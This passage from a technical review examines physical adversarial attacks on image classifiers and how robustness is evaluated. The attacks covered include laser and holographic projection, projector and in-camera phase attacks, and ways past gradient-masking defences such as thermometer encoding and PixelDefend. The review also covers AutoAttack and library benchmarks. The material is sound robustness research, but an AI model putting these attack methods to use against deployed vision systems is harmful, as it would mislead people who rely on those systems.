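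According to Zimmer and colleagues, earlier attacks with infrared lasers could only be untargeted because they had too few possible perturbations. Those attacks were as restricted in colour as this one. The main difference is that a laser spot is one large blob, while the film can light or shade each square separately. Control over the pattern therefore seems to matter more for a targeted attack than a choice of colours. This suggests that a single wavelength might also work for the tench, since Marcinkevage's program was also free to place its points. But the tench attack may be harder, because the traffic-sign network is small and has only 43 classes, and its attacker could light or shade large parts of the picture.

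Zimmer and colleagues' attacker finds adversarial examples under the colour constraint by random search, and a white-box attacker could find them the same way. Their results do not show how well gradients work under this constraint, because their attacker has no access to the weights.

### Pictures with a single channel

When the picture has one channel, the colour constraint disappears. The camera's response is a single number, so changing the laser's wavelength only makes the light look brighter or dimmer to the camera, and an attacker can make up for a weak response with more power. The only remaining constraint is that added light cannot darken the picture. Under the same assumptions as before, this constraint leaves half the attack's effect when the largest change to any pixel is fixed, and 71% when the Euclidean length of the change is fixed.

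Much of the evidence in this field comes from handwritten digits, which are greyscale images. Papernot and colleagues' 97% success with brightening alone is not evidence about the colour constraint, because those images have no colour to restrict.

A greyscale photograph can also go into a network built for colour if the program copies its one value into all three channels. The effect of changing that value is then the sum of the three gradient entries. In the three-input network this is $3 - 3 - 1 = -1$, whereas an attacker who could change the colours separately had a total effect of 7. The red and green entries cancel, which hides most of the network's weakness. Turning the photograph grey to simplify a colour attack could therefore give a very different result from keeping the colours and restricting the light.

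Zimmer and colleagues' near-infrared lamp shines into a colour camera, so it belongs with the lasers rather than with attacks on thermal cameras. A thermal camera records the heat radiation that objects give off, usually as one value per pixel, and doesn't register visible laser light. To change what it records, an attacker would have to make a surface look warmer or cooler, and both are possible. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection* (2026) reports that training on adversarial examples, combined with physical knowledge about infrared radiation, made six infrared object detectors more resistant to attack on three sets of images. The training also improved their accuracy on unaltered images. The attacks were not limited to changes that a beam of added light can make, so the result applies only partly to laser points.

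## Does the simulated result hold with real light?

Nobody has published evidence that the simulated result for the tench holds with real light. Marcinkevage's attack succeeded only in simulation. *Laser-based holography for projecting adversarial perturbations to attack image classifiers* claims success with a physical system, but its abstract doesn't give a rate. Other optical attacks, which use ordinary projectors or alter the light inside a camera, are better documented. Several of these worked on real objects, usually because the researchers had modeled the optics well in their simulation.

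### What the pixel equation leaves out

The equation in the previous section added light of brightness $a_i$ directly to pixel $i$. Real laser light first has to reflect off a surface, and some of the light meant for one pixel lands on others. A fuller forward model, the set of equations that predicts the recorded image, is

$$x_i' = \min\Big(1,\; x_i + r_i\, c \sum_j K_{ij}\, a_j\Big)$$

Here $r_i$ is the share of this wavelength that the surface reflects towards the camera, relative to the surface for which $c$ was measured. $K_{ij}$ is the share of the light meant for pixel $j$ that arrives at pixel $i$. The old equation is the special case in which every $r_i$ is 1 and all the light arrives where it should. Blur, misalignment and ghost images all move light to other pixels. The useful score for sending light to pixel $j$ becomes

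$$S_j = \sum_i K_{ij}\, r_i\, s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the score from the simpler equation.

In an invented example, four neighbouring pixels have scores of 0, −2, 3 and 1, and the attacker aims light at the third. A perfectly sharp point would score 3. If half the light reaches the third pixel and a quarter reaches each of its neighbours, the score falls to 1.25. If the blurred point also lands one pixel too far to the left, the score is −0.25, and the light helps the correct class. A camera usually records many more pixels than the 224 by 224 that a classifier receives, so a small shift on the sensor may not matter. But a pattern that depends on single classifier pixels needs light that is sharp and accurately placed.

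Reflectance can matter as much as blur. The mostly green laser of the earlier example needed a brightness of about 0.14 to turn the "fish" pixel into "frog". On a surface that reflects only a fifth as much green light, it would need about 0.69. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, include this effect in a model of a colour projector:

$$g = V\,\mathcal{M}(f) + b$$

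where $f$ is the colour that the computer sends to the projector for one pixel and $g$ is the colour that the camera records. $\mathcal{M}$ is the projector's response curve, $b$ is the background light, and $V$ is a 3 by 3 matrix that describes how the surface and the camera mix the colours. They find that an attack is hard when $V$ is close to singular, which means that different projected colours produce nearly the same recorded colour. A laser is an extreme case. A colour projector can move a recorded pixel around within a solid region of colours, but a laser can only move it along a line.

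The camera also adds errors. Nichols and Jasper (2018) point out in *Projecting Trouble* that a camera may change its colour balance in response to the added light, which alters pixels that the light never reached. Sensor noise also varies between photographs. Alignment is another problem for the tench, because the fish is not flat and the poster's homography is exact only for a flat surface.

Phan, Mannan and Heide show in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* that an attack's success can depend heavily on the camera's optics and processing. They altered a scene with a camper van so that the classifier labelled one camera system's picture "anole", a lizard, with 99% confidence. The same classifier still labelled the pictures from two other camera systems correctly. In tests on real hardware, their attacks succeeded 92% of the time when they targeted a particular image processor and 90% of the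 time when they targeted a particular lens.

Phan and colleagues also found that a simulation can produce realistic images and still be unreliable for computing attacks. They trained a neural network to imitate a camera's processor, because back-propagation cannot run through the processor itself. The network's images looked very similar to the real ones, but attacks computed with it often failed on the hardware, since a close visual match does not guarantee the accurate gradients an attack needs. In one example, the target was "Shetland", but the real system still classified the image as "snowbird". After they trained the network further on slightly altered versions of the images under attack, the real system classified the image as "Shetland" with 89% confidence.

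### How a hologram forms the pattern

The spatial light modulator in the poster's design splits one laser beam into many points by delaying the light by a different amount at each pixel. If the beam then passes through a lens, the light at the focus is the Fourier transform of the light leaving the modulator, so each point of the final image depends on every pixel of the modulator.

A camera records only brightness, so the phase of the light in the image is free. The phase on the modulator is what the program has to find. *Benchmarking the Gerchberg-Saxton Algorithm* (2020) traces the usual method to 1972, when it served to recover unknown phases from measured brightness. The algorithm moves back and forth between the modulator and the image. As *Ray Optics Approach to Holography* (2025) explains, it keeps the phase on each side and replaces the amplitude, which is the square root of the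 brightness:

1. Start with the amplitude of the desired image and any phase, and use the inverse Fourier transform to calculate the light at the modulator.
2. Keep the phase of the result, but replace its amplitude with that of the actual laser beam.
3. Use the Fourier transform to calculate the image that this light would form.
4. Keep the phase of that image, replace its amplitude with the desired one, and repeat.

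After enough rounds, the phase from step 2 is the hologram. The result is usually an approximation, because there may be no phase pattern that produces the desired image exactly.

A real modulator can show only a limited number of phase values. In the simulations in *Benchmarking the Gerchberg-Saxton Algorithm*, a continuous range improved the result by less than 1% over 64 values. With only two values, the algorithm often cycled between solutions. This matters for a digital micromirror device, whose mirrors are either on or off. *Binarized Gerchberg Saxton Algorithm for Hologram Generation Using a Digital Micromirror Device* (2019) reports that setting half of the phases to 1 and the other half to 0 gives a poor image, and that building the two-value limit into the algorithm improves the simulated image considerably.

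### Where do the ghost beams come from?

A hologram made only of real numbers always produces two copies of the pattern. If $h(x)$ is the light leaving the modulator, the light in the image is

$$H(u) = \sum_x h(x)\, e^{-2\pi i\, u \cdot x}$$

Taking the complex conjugate reverses the sign in the exponent. If $h$ is real, nothing else changes, so

$$H(u)^* = H(-u), \qquad |H(u)|^2 = |H(-u)|^2$$

Every point in the image then has an equally bright point directly opposite it across the centre. This is the twin image, a copy of the pattern rotated by 180 degrees. *Twin image elimination in digital holography by combination of Fourier transformations* (2013), which deals with reconstructing recorded objects, writes the result as $A_1 g(x,y) + A_2 g(-x,-y)$, so removing the twin means making $A_2$ zero.

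A four-pixel hologram shows the effect. It is meant to send all the light to position 1, whose mirror image is position −1.

| Hologram | Values | Brightness at 0 | At 1 | At 2 | At −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase only | 1, $i$, −1, $-i$ | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Its real part | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Real and never negative | 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The phase hologram sends all the light to the intended point. Its real part splits the light equally between that point and its twin image. A device that can only dim light cannot show negative values, and shifting the values up to avoid them adds a bright spot in the centre.

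*Generalized Optics-Free Cross-Correlation Ghost Imaging via Holographic Projection* (2026) writes the same step as a formula. The real part of a phase hologram $e^{i\varphi}$ is $\frac12 e^{i\varphi} + \frac12 e^{-i\varphi}$, and the second term produces the twin. There the hologram also focuses the light, without a lens, so the twin is out of focus and spreads into noise.

Marcinkevage's poster attributes the ghost beams to the Gerchberg-Saxton algorithm, which it says "does not account for asymmetry". This explanation is incomplete, because the algorithm can produce an asymmetric pattern if the modulator can display the computed phases, as the phase-only row of the table illustrates. The symmetry appears when a program or a device reduces the hologram to real values.

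The poster also describes the ghosts as less intense than the intended pattern, whereas a purely real hologram would make them equally bright. One possible cause is a modulator that shows only part of the requested phase range. Suppose it turns each phase $\varphi$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ into $s\varphi$, with $s$ below 1. Expanding $e^{is\varphi}$ as a Fourier series gives a term in $e^{i\varphi}$ for the pattern and a term in $e^{-i\varphi}$ for the twin. The ratio of their brightnesses is

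$$\left(\frac{1-s}{1+s}\right)^2$$

The twin is a ninth as bright as the pattern with half the phase range, and about 1.2% as bright with 80% of the range. The other terms of the series correspond to light that goes elsewhere, which could explain the "large field of extra points" that the poster also mentions. The poster does not identify the modulator, so this is only a possible explanation.

Crosstalk between the modulator's pixels, in which the setting of one pixel affects its neighbours, can also make the real result differ from the simulated one. Wojcik, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Digital twin for full field-of-view Fraunhofer holographic patterning*, saw a ghost copy rotated by 180 degrees when they calculated holograms for an ideal modulator and displayed them on a real one. They attribute the ghost to crosstalk. They had used gradient descent, so a ghost can appear without the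 Gerchberg-Saxton algorithm. When they recalculated the holograms with a measured model of their system, the ghost disappeared.

Neural Beam Fooling, the 2025 Penn State paper's method for projecting the perturbation with the Gerchberg-Saxton algorithm, addresses the same problem with an "adaptive filtering step" that suppresses twin images. The abstract does not describe how the filter works or how much of the twin remains. A twin is expected because the system uses a micromirror device, whose hologram consists of ones and zeros. The focused image stays symmetric however the hologram is changed, as long as the hologram's values are real. The filter must therefore deal with the twin in another way, such as blocking it, keeping it away from the object or spreading it out of focus.

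A twin's points land on pixels that the attacker did not choose. If these points miss the object and the background has little influence on the label, they only waste light. Otherwise they may strengthen either class, and a simulation that leaves them out cannot predict which.

### How large are the projection errors?

Zimmermann, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of aberrations in SLM-based far-field holography*, measured how much projected images differed from the intended ones. They fitted a model of their projector to camera recordings, calculated holograms with it, and then repeated the process with one part of the model left out. The table converts their decibel figures into the typical error as a share of the brightest possible value. Speckle contrast is the typical variation in brightness across an area that should be uniform, divided by the area's average brightness.

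| Model used to calculate the hologram | Typical error | Speckle contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal projector | 18.0% | 0.45 |
| Without phase aberrations | 16.4% | 0.37 |
| With uniform illumination | 10.3% | 0.15 |
| Without crosstalk | 9.7% | 0.15 |
| With a linear phase response | 9.3% | 0.14 |
| Full model | 8.7% | 0.11 |

Most of the improvement came from measuring phase aberrations, the distortions that the lenses and the modulator's uneven surface add to the beam. In Wojcik and colleagues' system, crosstalk was the worst problem: with the modulator set to twice its usual phase range, leaving crosstalk out of the model turned the projected image into noise. The phase response differed from its specification by 14%, but of the four effects they tested, this one did the least damage when ignored. An attacker or evaluator therefore cannot infer one projector's error from tests on another.

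Even after calibration, Wojcik and colleagues' model predicted better image quality than the camera recorded for every pattern they compared. The model reproduced the noise patterns closely, but it did not account for laser fluctuations and some other effects.

Whether errors of this size would defeat an attack depends on the pattern. If the brightest part of a projected pattern adds 0.2 to a recorded pixel value, an error of 8.7% is about 0.017, or 4.4/255. With an ideal model, the error would be about 9.2/255. Digital attacks often limit the change to each pixel to 8/255, so a faint pattern over the whole image could be no stronger than the projector's errors. The effects of random errors on the margin mostly cancel, as those of random pixel changes do, but blur and displacement weaken the pattern. A few bright points should be easier to project than a detailed image. Wojcik and colleagues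 found that concentrating the light in a smaller area improved the contrast.

### A simulation that matched the hardware

The best-documented comparison comes from Kim, Kim and Song (2021), in *Light Lies*. Their attack adds no light. It uses a spatial light modulator inside the camera's optics to change the phase of the incoming light, which has the effect of a specially shaped blur. The recorded image is

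$$X = |h|^2 \otimes X_{\text{img}}$$

where $X_{\text{img}}$ is the image before the modulator, $\otimes$ means convolution, and $h$ is the Fourier transform of the light pattern that the modulator sets. Because each step has a gradient, back-propagation can run through the classifier and this equation to the phases. Kim and colleagues looked for phases that raised the cross-entropy loss and changed the picture little. They started with a heavy penalty on visible change and reduced it until the label was wrong.

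The simulation tested 1,000 images against three ImageNet networks. The control used random phase patterns that distorted the images by about the same amount as the attack.

| Network | Accuracy without attack | With optimised phases | With random phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.896 | 0.334 | 0.894 |
| VGG16 | 0.840 | 0.260 | 0.828 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.860 | 0.323 | 0.860 |

The random patterns had almost no effect, so distortion alone does not explain the errors. The attack patterns were also specific to each network. Those made for ResNet50 left VGG16 with an accuracy of 0.792.

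Kim and colleagues then placed ten real objects, including a ruler, a syringe and a paintbrush, in front of the camera. In simulation and on the hardware, ResNet50 and VGG16 both recognised all ten objects without the attack and none with it. In one example, the paintbrush was classified as a "mortar" both in simulation and on the hardware. Under similarly visible defocus, astigmatism and spherical aberration, ResNet50 still recognised all ten objects and VGG16 recognised nine. These ordinary distortions used phase changes of up to about 3 radians, while the attack needed only about 0.5.

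Ten successes out of ten are impressive, but if the objects were a random sample, the true success rate could still be as low as about 74%. The objects also seem to have been easy targets. In the large simulation, the attack removed about 63% of ResNet50's correct answers, and at that rate the chance of fooling it on all ten objects would be about 1%. Low initial confidence may be part of the reason, since the network gave one object's correct label only 30.7% confidence before any attack.

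For the tench, the study is evidence that a white-box attack can still work with real optics when the forward model is accurate. It is weaker evidence about laser points, because a modulator inside the camera is not affected by the object's reflectance or the angle between a laser and the camera, and it can darken parts of the picture as well as brighten them.

Hodes and colleagues extend this kind of phase attack with a black-box method. Their program changes shaped regions of the modulator and uses the network's final logits to estimate the effect of each change. Their best average success rate, 63%, is close to the share of correct answers that Kim and colleagues' gradient attack removed, although the two teams may have counted successes differently. The abstract by Hodes and colleagues gives no success rate for the physical test, so how closely the simulation matches the hardware is unknown.

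### Projecting light onto real objects

Projector attacks are closer to the tench example because the light has to reflect off the object. Gnanasambandam and colleagues ran projected gradient descent through their projector model to try to make networks assign labels chosen in advance to four real objects. They attacked each object 16 times, once for each combination of four target labels, two networks and two measures of perturbation size.

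| Object | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Cardigan | 16 of 16 |
| Basketball | 8 of 16 |
| Mug | 4 of 16 |
| Teddy bear | 3 of 16 |
| All | 31 of 64 (48%) |

The object mattered far more than the network, as 17 of 32 attacks succeeded on VGG-16 and 14 on ResNet-50. Gnanasambandam and colleagues attribute this to the objects' surfaces. Rough fabric responds well to projected light, while the projector can produce few colours on a shiny or strongly coloured surface. Attacks also failed when the camera's sensitivity was so high that many pixels were already at their maximum. They conclude that the attack cannot be made invisible in general, because the light has to overcome these losses.

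A separate test shows that the forward model helps. Gnanasambandam and colleagues attacked a book with 15 random target labels, and 10 attacks worked with their model. An earlier method, which used one colour correction for the whole scene, worked for 3 of those 10 labels and none of the other 5. A difference this one-sided would be unlikely by chance, but the test used only one object.

In *CAPAA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) replaced the equations with a neural network that learns to predict what the camera will record. Their attack combines the gradients of three classifiers and concentrates the light on the parts of the object that those classifiers rely on. They tested untargeted attacks on ten arrangements of objects, with seven camera positions or zoom settings for each. The average success rate was 82.02%, compared with 64.68% for SPAA, an earlier attack that also learns to predict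 the camera's image. Concentrating the light made the pattern less visible but did not change the average success rate.

The rate fell to between 29% and 58% against four classifiers that were not used to compute the patterns. SPAA's rate was only two to four percentage points lower on each. Li and colleagues compared their method with other attacks but not with random patterns of the same strength. Any strong pattern of light, or an unfamiliar camera angle, could therefore have caused some of the classifiers' mistakes.

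Targeted attacks were much harder. Li and colleagues warn that an attack that works in simulation may fail on the real object. In their example, a teddy bear that should have been classified as a "rooster" was classified as a "hen". If a simulated attack stops as soon as the target class has the highest score, a small projection error can push a similar class above it. Li and colleagues therefore kept strengthening the attack until the target scored well above the other classes. The same problem could affect the tench, since ImageNet includes other frogs besides the bullfrog.

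### Is it the pattern, or just the light?

Nichols and Jasper's experiments show why a successful attack needs controls. They used a gradient-free search to choose the colour and position of one projected square. In their first tests, the square lowered a network's probability for a printed picture of a horse from 98% to 22%, and for a toy car from 89% to 43%. They then tested one toy for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and added two controls: plain white light from the projector, and white light with a square of random colour and position.

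The light had no noticeable effect on four of the toys, including the horse and a different car. The table gives the average probability of the correct class for the other six.

| Toy | No added light | White light | Random square | Optimised square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.000 | 0.151 | 0.114 | 0.133 |
| Cat | 0.990 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| Deer | 0.999 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.473 |
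| Dog | 0.993 | 0.512 | 0.482 | 0.386 |
| Frog | 0.888 | 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.071 |
| Truck | 1.000 | 0.832 | 0.818 | 0.826 |

The optimised square did better than both controls only on the dog and the deer. It also appeared to fool the network on the airplane, the cat and the frog, but white light alone did about as well on the airplane and slightly better on the other two.

The test somewhat understates the effect of the optimised square, because the square's averages include all 200 patterns that the search tried, many of them poor. The white background had also already caused most of the drop in the cat's and the frog's probabilities, so the square could lower them only a little further. The best pattern brought the dog's probability down to 0.123, while the lowest value under white light was 0.390. However, a low value is more likely to turn up among 200 photographs than among the 20 taken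 under each control.

By contrast, Gnanasambandam and colleagues used an object under uniform projector light as their baseline, and say that most classifiers still work under such light. This is compatible with Nichols and Jasper's finding, because the two experiments used different networks, objects and strengths of light. Nichols and Jasper's network, for example, was built for pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels. An experimenter therefore has to measure the effect of plain light for each setup.

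### Controls for a single-wavelength simulation

The tench example is meant to show that back-propagation found places where laser light would change the label. To support this claim, an experimenter has to rule out simpler explanations by changing one feature of the light at a time.

| Comparison | Simpler explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| The same photograph without added light | The network already had the wrong label |
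| The same number of points, with the same size, colour and brightness, in random places | Any bright points would have worked |
| Uniform light of the same colour | A change in overall colour or brightness was enough |
| Points placed for a different wavelength | Matching the places to the laser made no difference |

The last comparison would test the main idea of the Wavelength-Specific Map Attack. All the comparisons are cheap to run in simulation because they need no optical equipment.

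Uniform light needs to be tested at several strengths. If seven points each add 1 to one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, spreading the same total over 50,176 pixels adds only 0.00014 to each, which is too little to store in an 8-bit image. Matching the Euclidean length of the change instead adds about 0.012 per pixel, or 3/255. Tests with stronger uniform light would show the strength at which the colour cast alone begins to change labels.

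The random points must also get as many attempts as the attack. If each random arrangement has a 10% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, at least one of 50 will succeed 99.5% of the time. An attack that tries 50 arrangements and keeps the best would then look powerful even if its gradients were useless. Duan and colleagues' simulated laser beams suggest this is a realistic concern, since the network often gave a wrong label even with the beam in a fixed position.

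A test on one image cannot distinguish between these explanations. One success in one attempt is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any true success rate from about 2.5% to 100%. With 100 randomly chosen images and a success rate near 60%, the margin of error falls to about 10 percentage points, and with 1,000 images to about 3. The experimenter should run the attack and the random points on the same images, and count the images on which only one works.

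Choosing the target label beforehand makes the test stricter, because random light may often produce some wrong label but will rarely produce a particular one out of a thousand. In Duan and colleagues' test, even the class that gained most from the light received only about 2.5% of the images. If Marcinkevage had chosen "bullfrog" in advance, the one success would be much stronger evidence that the placement mattered than if any wrong label counted.

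If the experimenter then moves to real light, it is useful to measure both the share of all attempts that succeed and the share of simulated successes that also succeed on the hardware. Each pattern also needs several photographs, because the network's output can vary widely under the same light. The probability that Nichols and Jasper's network assigned to the toy airplane ranged from 0.017 to 0.997 under the same white light.

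## How is resistance measured, and what improves it?

Researchers measure resistance by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after the strongest attack they tried within a budget. Suppose an evaluator runs several attacks on $N$ images, and attack $a$ finds the perturbation $\delta_{a,j}$ for image $j$. The robust accuracy is then

$$R(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\,\min_a\; \mathbb{1}\left[\text{the label of } x_j + \delta_{a,j} \text{ is } y_j\right]$$

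where the bracket counts as 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. One successful attack is enough to lose an image. Suppose two attacks each fool a network on half of the images, but on different halves. The better attack alone would give a robust accuracy of 50%, while the formula gives 0%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend combining attacks image by image in this way.

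Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without the attack's budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a PreAct ResNet-18 trained to resist attacks had a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 46.95% at a budget of 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

Measured robust accuracy is also only an upper limit on a classifier's true robust accuracy, because a better attack can lower the figure but never raise it. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker needs to find only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that none exists.

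### Defences that only hid the gradient

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to resist white-box attacks, but without mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, which misled attacks with unhelpful gradients but left adversarial examples in place. The researchers defeated six of these seven completely and one partly, within the budgets that the defences' inventors had chosen.

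Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues used the workaround described earlier for rounding, replacing the encoding with a smooth ramp in the backward pass.

Other defences add randomness, for example by resizing the image by a random amount before classifying it. A single gradient then reflects only one random draw, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. Against a defence that randomly switches off units in the network, averaging over ten draws was enough.

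Before classification, PixelDefend cleans the image with a generative model, a network that has learned what ordinary pictures look like. The gradient shrinks to almost nothing as it passes back through the many calculations this takes. But a cleaned image is nearly the same as the original, so the attacker can skip them in the backward pass and treat the slope of the cleaning step as 1.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy under the inventors' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
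|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding the image | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

In the second row, the encoding reduced resistance. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, gives about 50% accuracy at the same budget without any encoding. The combined network was trained against a weak attack and did not resist a stronger one.

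The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, and the other network kept 15% at half that budget.

### Signs of a faulty test

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspect the attack instead of trusting the defence:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
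- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget does not lead to much more success.

Each of these contradicts something that must hold for a competent attack. A white-box attacker can ignore the gradients and do whatever a black-box attacker does, so if the white-box attack does worse, the gradients misdirected the search. The list does not cover every case of masking, but checking it would have flagged the 80% accuracy claimed for thermometer encoding. In its inventors' own tests, adversarial examples made on another network had already reduced the model's accuracy to 67%.

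Projected gradient descent (PGD) can get stuck early, as Croce and Hein found in the 1,000-step runs described earlier, so running it for more steps is a weaker check of resistance than it seems.

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers by trial and error. The network guesses a label, half the time completely at random, and training reinforces the guess only if it is right. This training is noisy and took 2,000 passes through the data instead of 100. The next table gives the accuracy of four small CIFAR-10 networks under attack. The attacks have different budgets, so the figures are comparable down a column but not across a row.

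| Training | PGD | Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Square Attack | Examples made on the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.0% | 15.4% | 11.6% | 5.8% |
| Trial and error | 55.8% | 16.7% | 12.0% | 8.3% |
| Ordinary, with adversarial training | 5.0% | 24.9% | 19.6% | 9.5% |
| Trial and error, with adversarial training | 48.6% | 36.3% | 32.4% | 30.9% |

Trial-and-error training appears to improve resistance greatly under PGD, but it adds at most three points under the other three attacks. The PGD result was already suspect because the attack's budget was a Euclidean length of 7. On an image with 3,072 values, that allows an average change of about 32/255 to every value, four times the usual limit. PGD also gives the wrong ranking of the networks. The second network resists PGD better than the fourth, but the fourth resists the other three attacks far better.

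Zou and colleagues explain the failure by tracking the gradient during the attack. On the ordinary network, successive gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8. On the trial-and-error network, the cosine was about −0.2, so each step partly undid the one before, and the gradients were also about a sixth as long. They conclude that trial-and-error training hides adversarial examples without removing them. Their evidence for combining it with adversarial training is stronger, since the combined network scored best in three of the four columns. But that evidence comes from small networks, and the adversarial training used only one-step attacks with a budget of 3/255.

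### AutoAttack as a minimum test

Croce and Hein's answer to such mistakes was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to adjust:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
2. Auto-PGD with the divided margin, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest perturbation, also aimed at nine classes.
4. Square Attack, which changes randomly placed squares and uses no gradients, with 5,000 tries per image.

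The white-box attacks take 100 steps per run. The mix of attacks matters more than any single attack because the divided-margin loss may still work when the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, and the random-squares attack does not depend on gradients, which can all be misleading.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 classifiers. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, but do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) states that it is widely regarded as the most reliable benchmark.

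Inventors can design a defence specifically to pass a standard test, so Athalye and colleagues also ask for an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. They add that slowing an attacker down does not count as robustness. If an attack takes ten seconds instead of one but succeeds equally often, the network is no more robust.

### One attack, two libraries

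Most evaluators download an attack from a software library instead of writing their own, and implementations differ between libraries. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, allowing each implementation at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

Their score does not depend on a single budget. For each attack, they plot robust accuracy against the budget and measure the area $A$ under the curve. A good attack makes the curve drop early and leaves a small area. They then build an ideal attack by taking, for each image, the smallest successful perturbation that any implementation found. Its curve reaches zero at some budget $\epsilon_0$ and has the area $A^*$. If $\rho$ is the accuracy without an attack, the optimality score is

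$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A^*}$$

An attack that never succeeds leaves the whole rectangle $\rho\,\epsilon_0$ and scores 0, while one that matches the ideal scores 1. For example, if the accuracy $\rho$ is 0.9, $\epsilon_0$ is 1 and the ideal area is 0.45, an attack that leaves an area of 0.54 scores $(0.9 - 0.54)/(0.9 - 0.45) = 0.8$.

Auto-PGD with a limit on the sum of all changes scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original version and 26% in the ART library. With no limit on the perturbation, the success rates were 100% and 98.8%, so ART's version did fool the networks but needed much larger perturbations. Cinà and colleagues traced this to one default setting, the number of random points from which the attack starts at each limit. ART uses five and the original uses one, so ART's version used up its passes before it had tried the smaller limits. The gap would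 probably be smaller with unlimited computation.

On ImageNet, however, with a limit on the largest change, the original version scored only 39.1%, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues point to the loss, which was cross-entropy in the original and the divided margin in AdvLib. They also found programming errors, including one that crashes a version of DeepFool during batch processing.

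*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a short account of the same benchmark, warns that a classifier can pass a robustness test with a weak attack and still be easy to fool. It advises users to audit an implementation before relying on it. No attack in the benchmark reached 100% across all networks, which supports running several. The benchmark covers only untargeted gradient attacks, and its ideal attack is just the best of those tested, so even a score near 1 does not rule out smaller perturbations.

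### Does the path of an attack reveal more?

Robust accuracy measures only whether attacks succeed. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) asked whether an attack's intermediate steps could be used to distinguish robust networks from weak ones. He trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, either normally or against PGD with a budget of 0.1 or 0.2.

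| | Normal | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 91.6% | 86.0% | 84.4% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.1 | 0% | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.2 | 0% | 8.4% | 68.2% |

Resistance learned at one budget nearly vanished at twice that budget. Durgule then recorded a 20-step attack at 0.1 on 3,000 images per network. The average loss followed almost the same curve for the two adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.388 for one and 0.440 for the other. Successive gradients agreed more in the network trained at 0.1 than in the one trained at 0.2, with average cosines of 0.758 and 0.198 at the first step, so steadier gradients did not indicate greater resistance. In Durgule's view, only the number of steps before the label changed clearly distinguished the networks.

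The comparison reveals less than it seems to, because he recorded the paths at a budget of 0.1, where the two adversarially trained networks are about equally robust and similar loss curves are expected. The step counts can't differ much between those two networks either. Based on the accuracies in the table, at least about 85% of initially correct images should stay correctly classified through the whole attack on one network, and 89% on the other. Step counts do distinguish both from the normal network, which typically failed at the first step, but robust accuracy already shows that difference.

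Zou and colleagues' trial-and-error network had unstable gradients and almost no real resistance, while Durgule's network with the less steady gradients was the more resistant one. Unsteady gradients are therefore a reason to run more attacks, but they don't establish whether a network is resistant. However, Durgule used one small network and did not run AutoAttack.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss after the worst perturbation within the budget:

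$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right]$$

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the program approximates it with an attack. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run PGD on each image to raise its loss.
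3. Keep the altered images fixed and compute the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights.
4. Change the weights slightly to lower that loss, then take the next batch.

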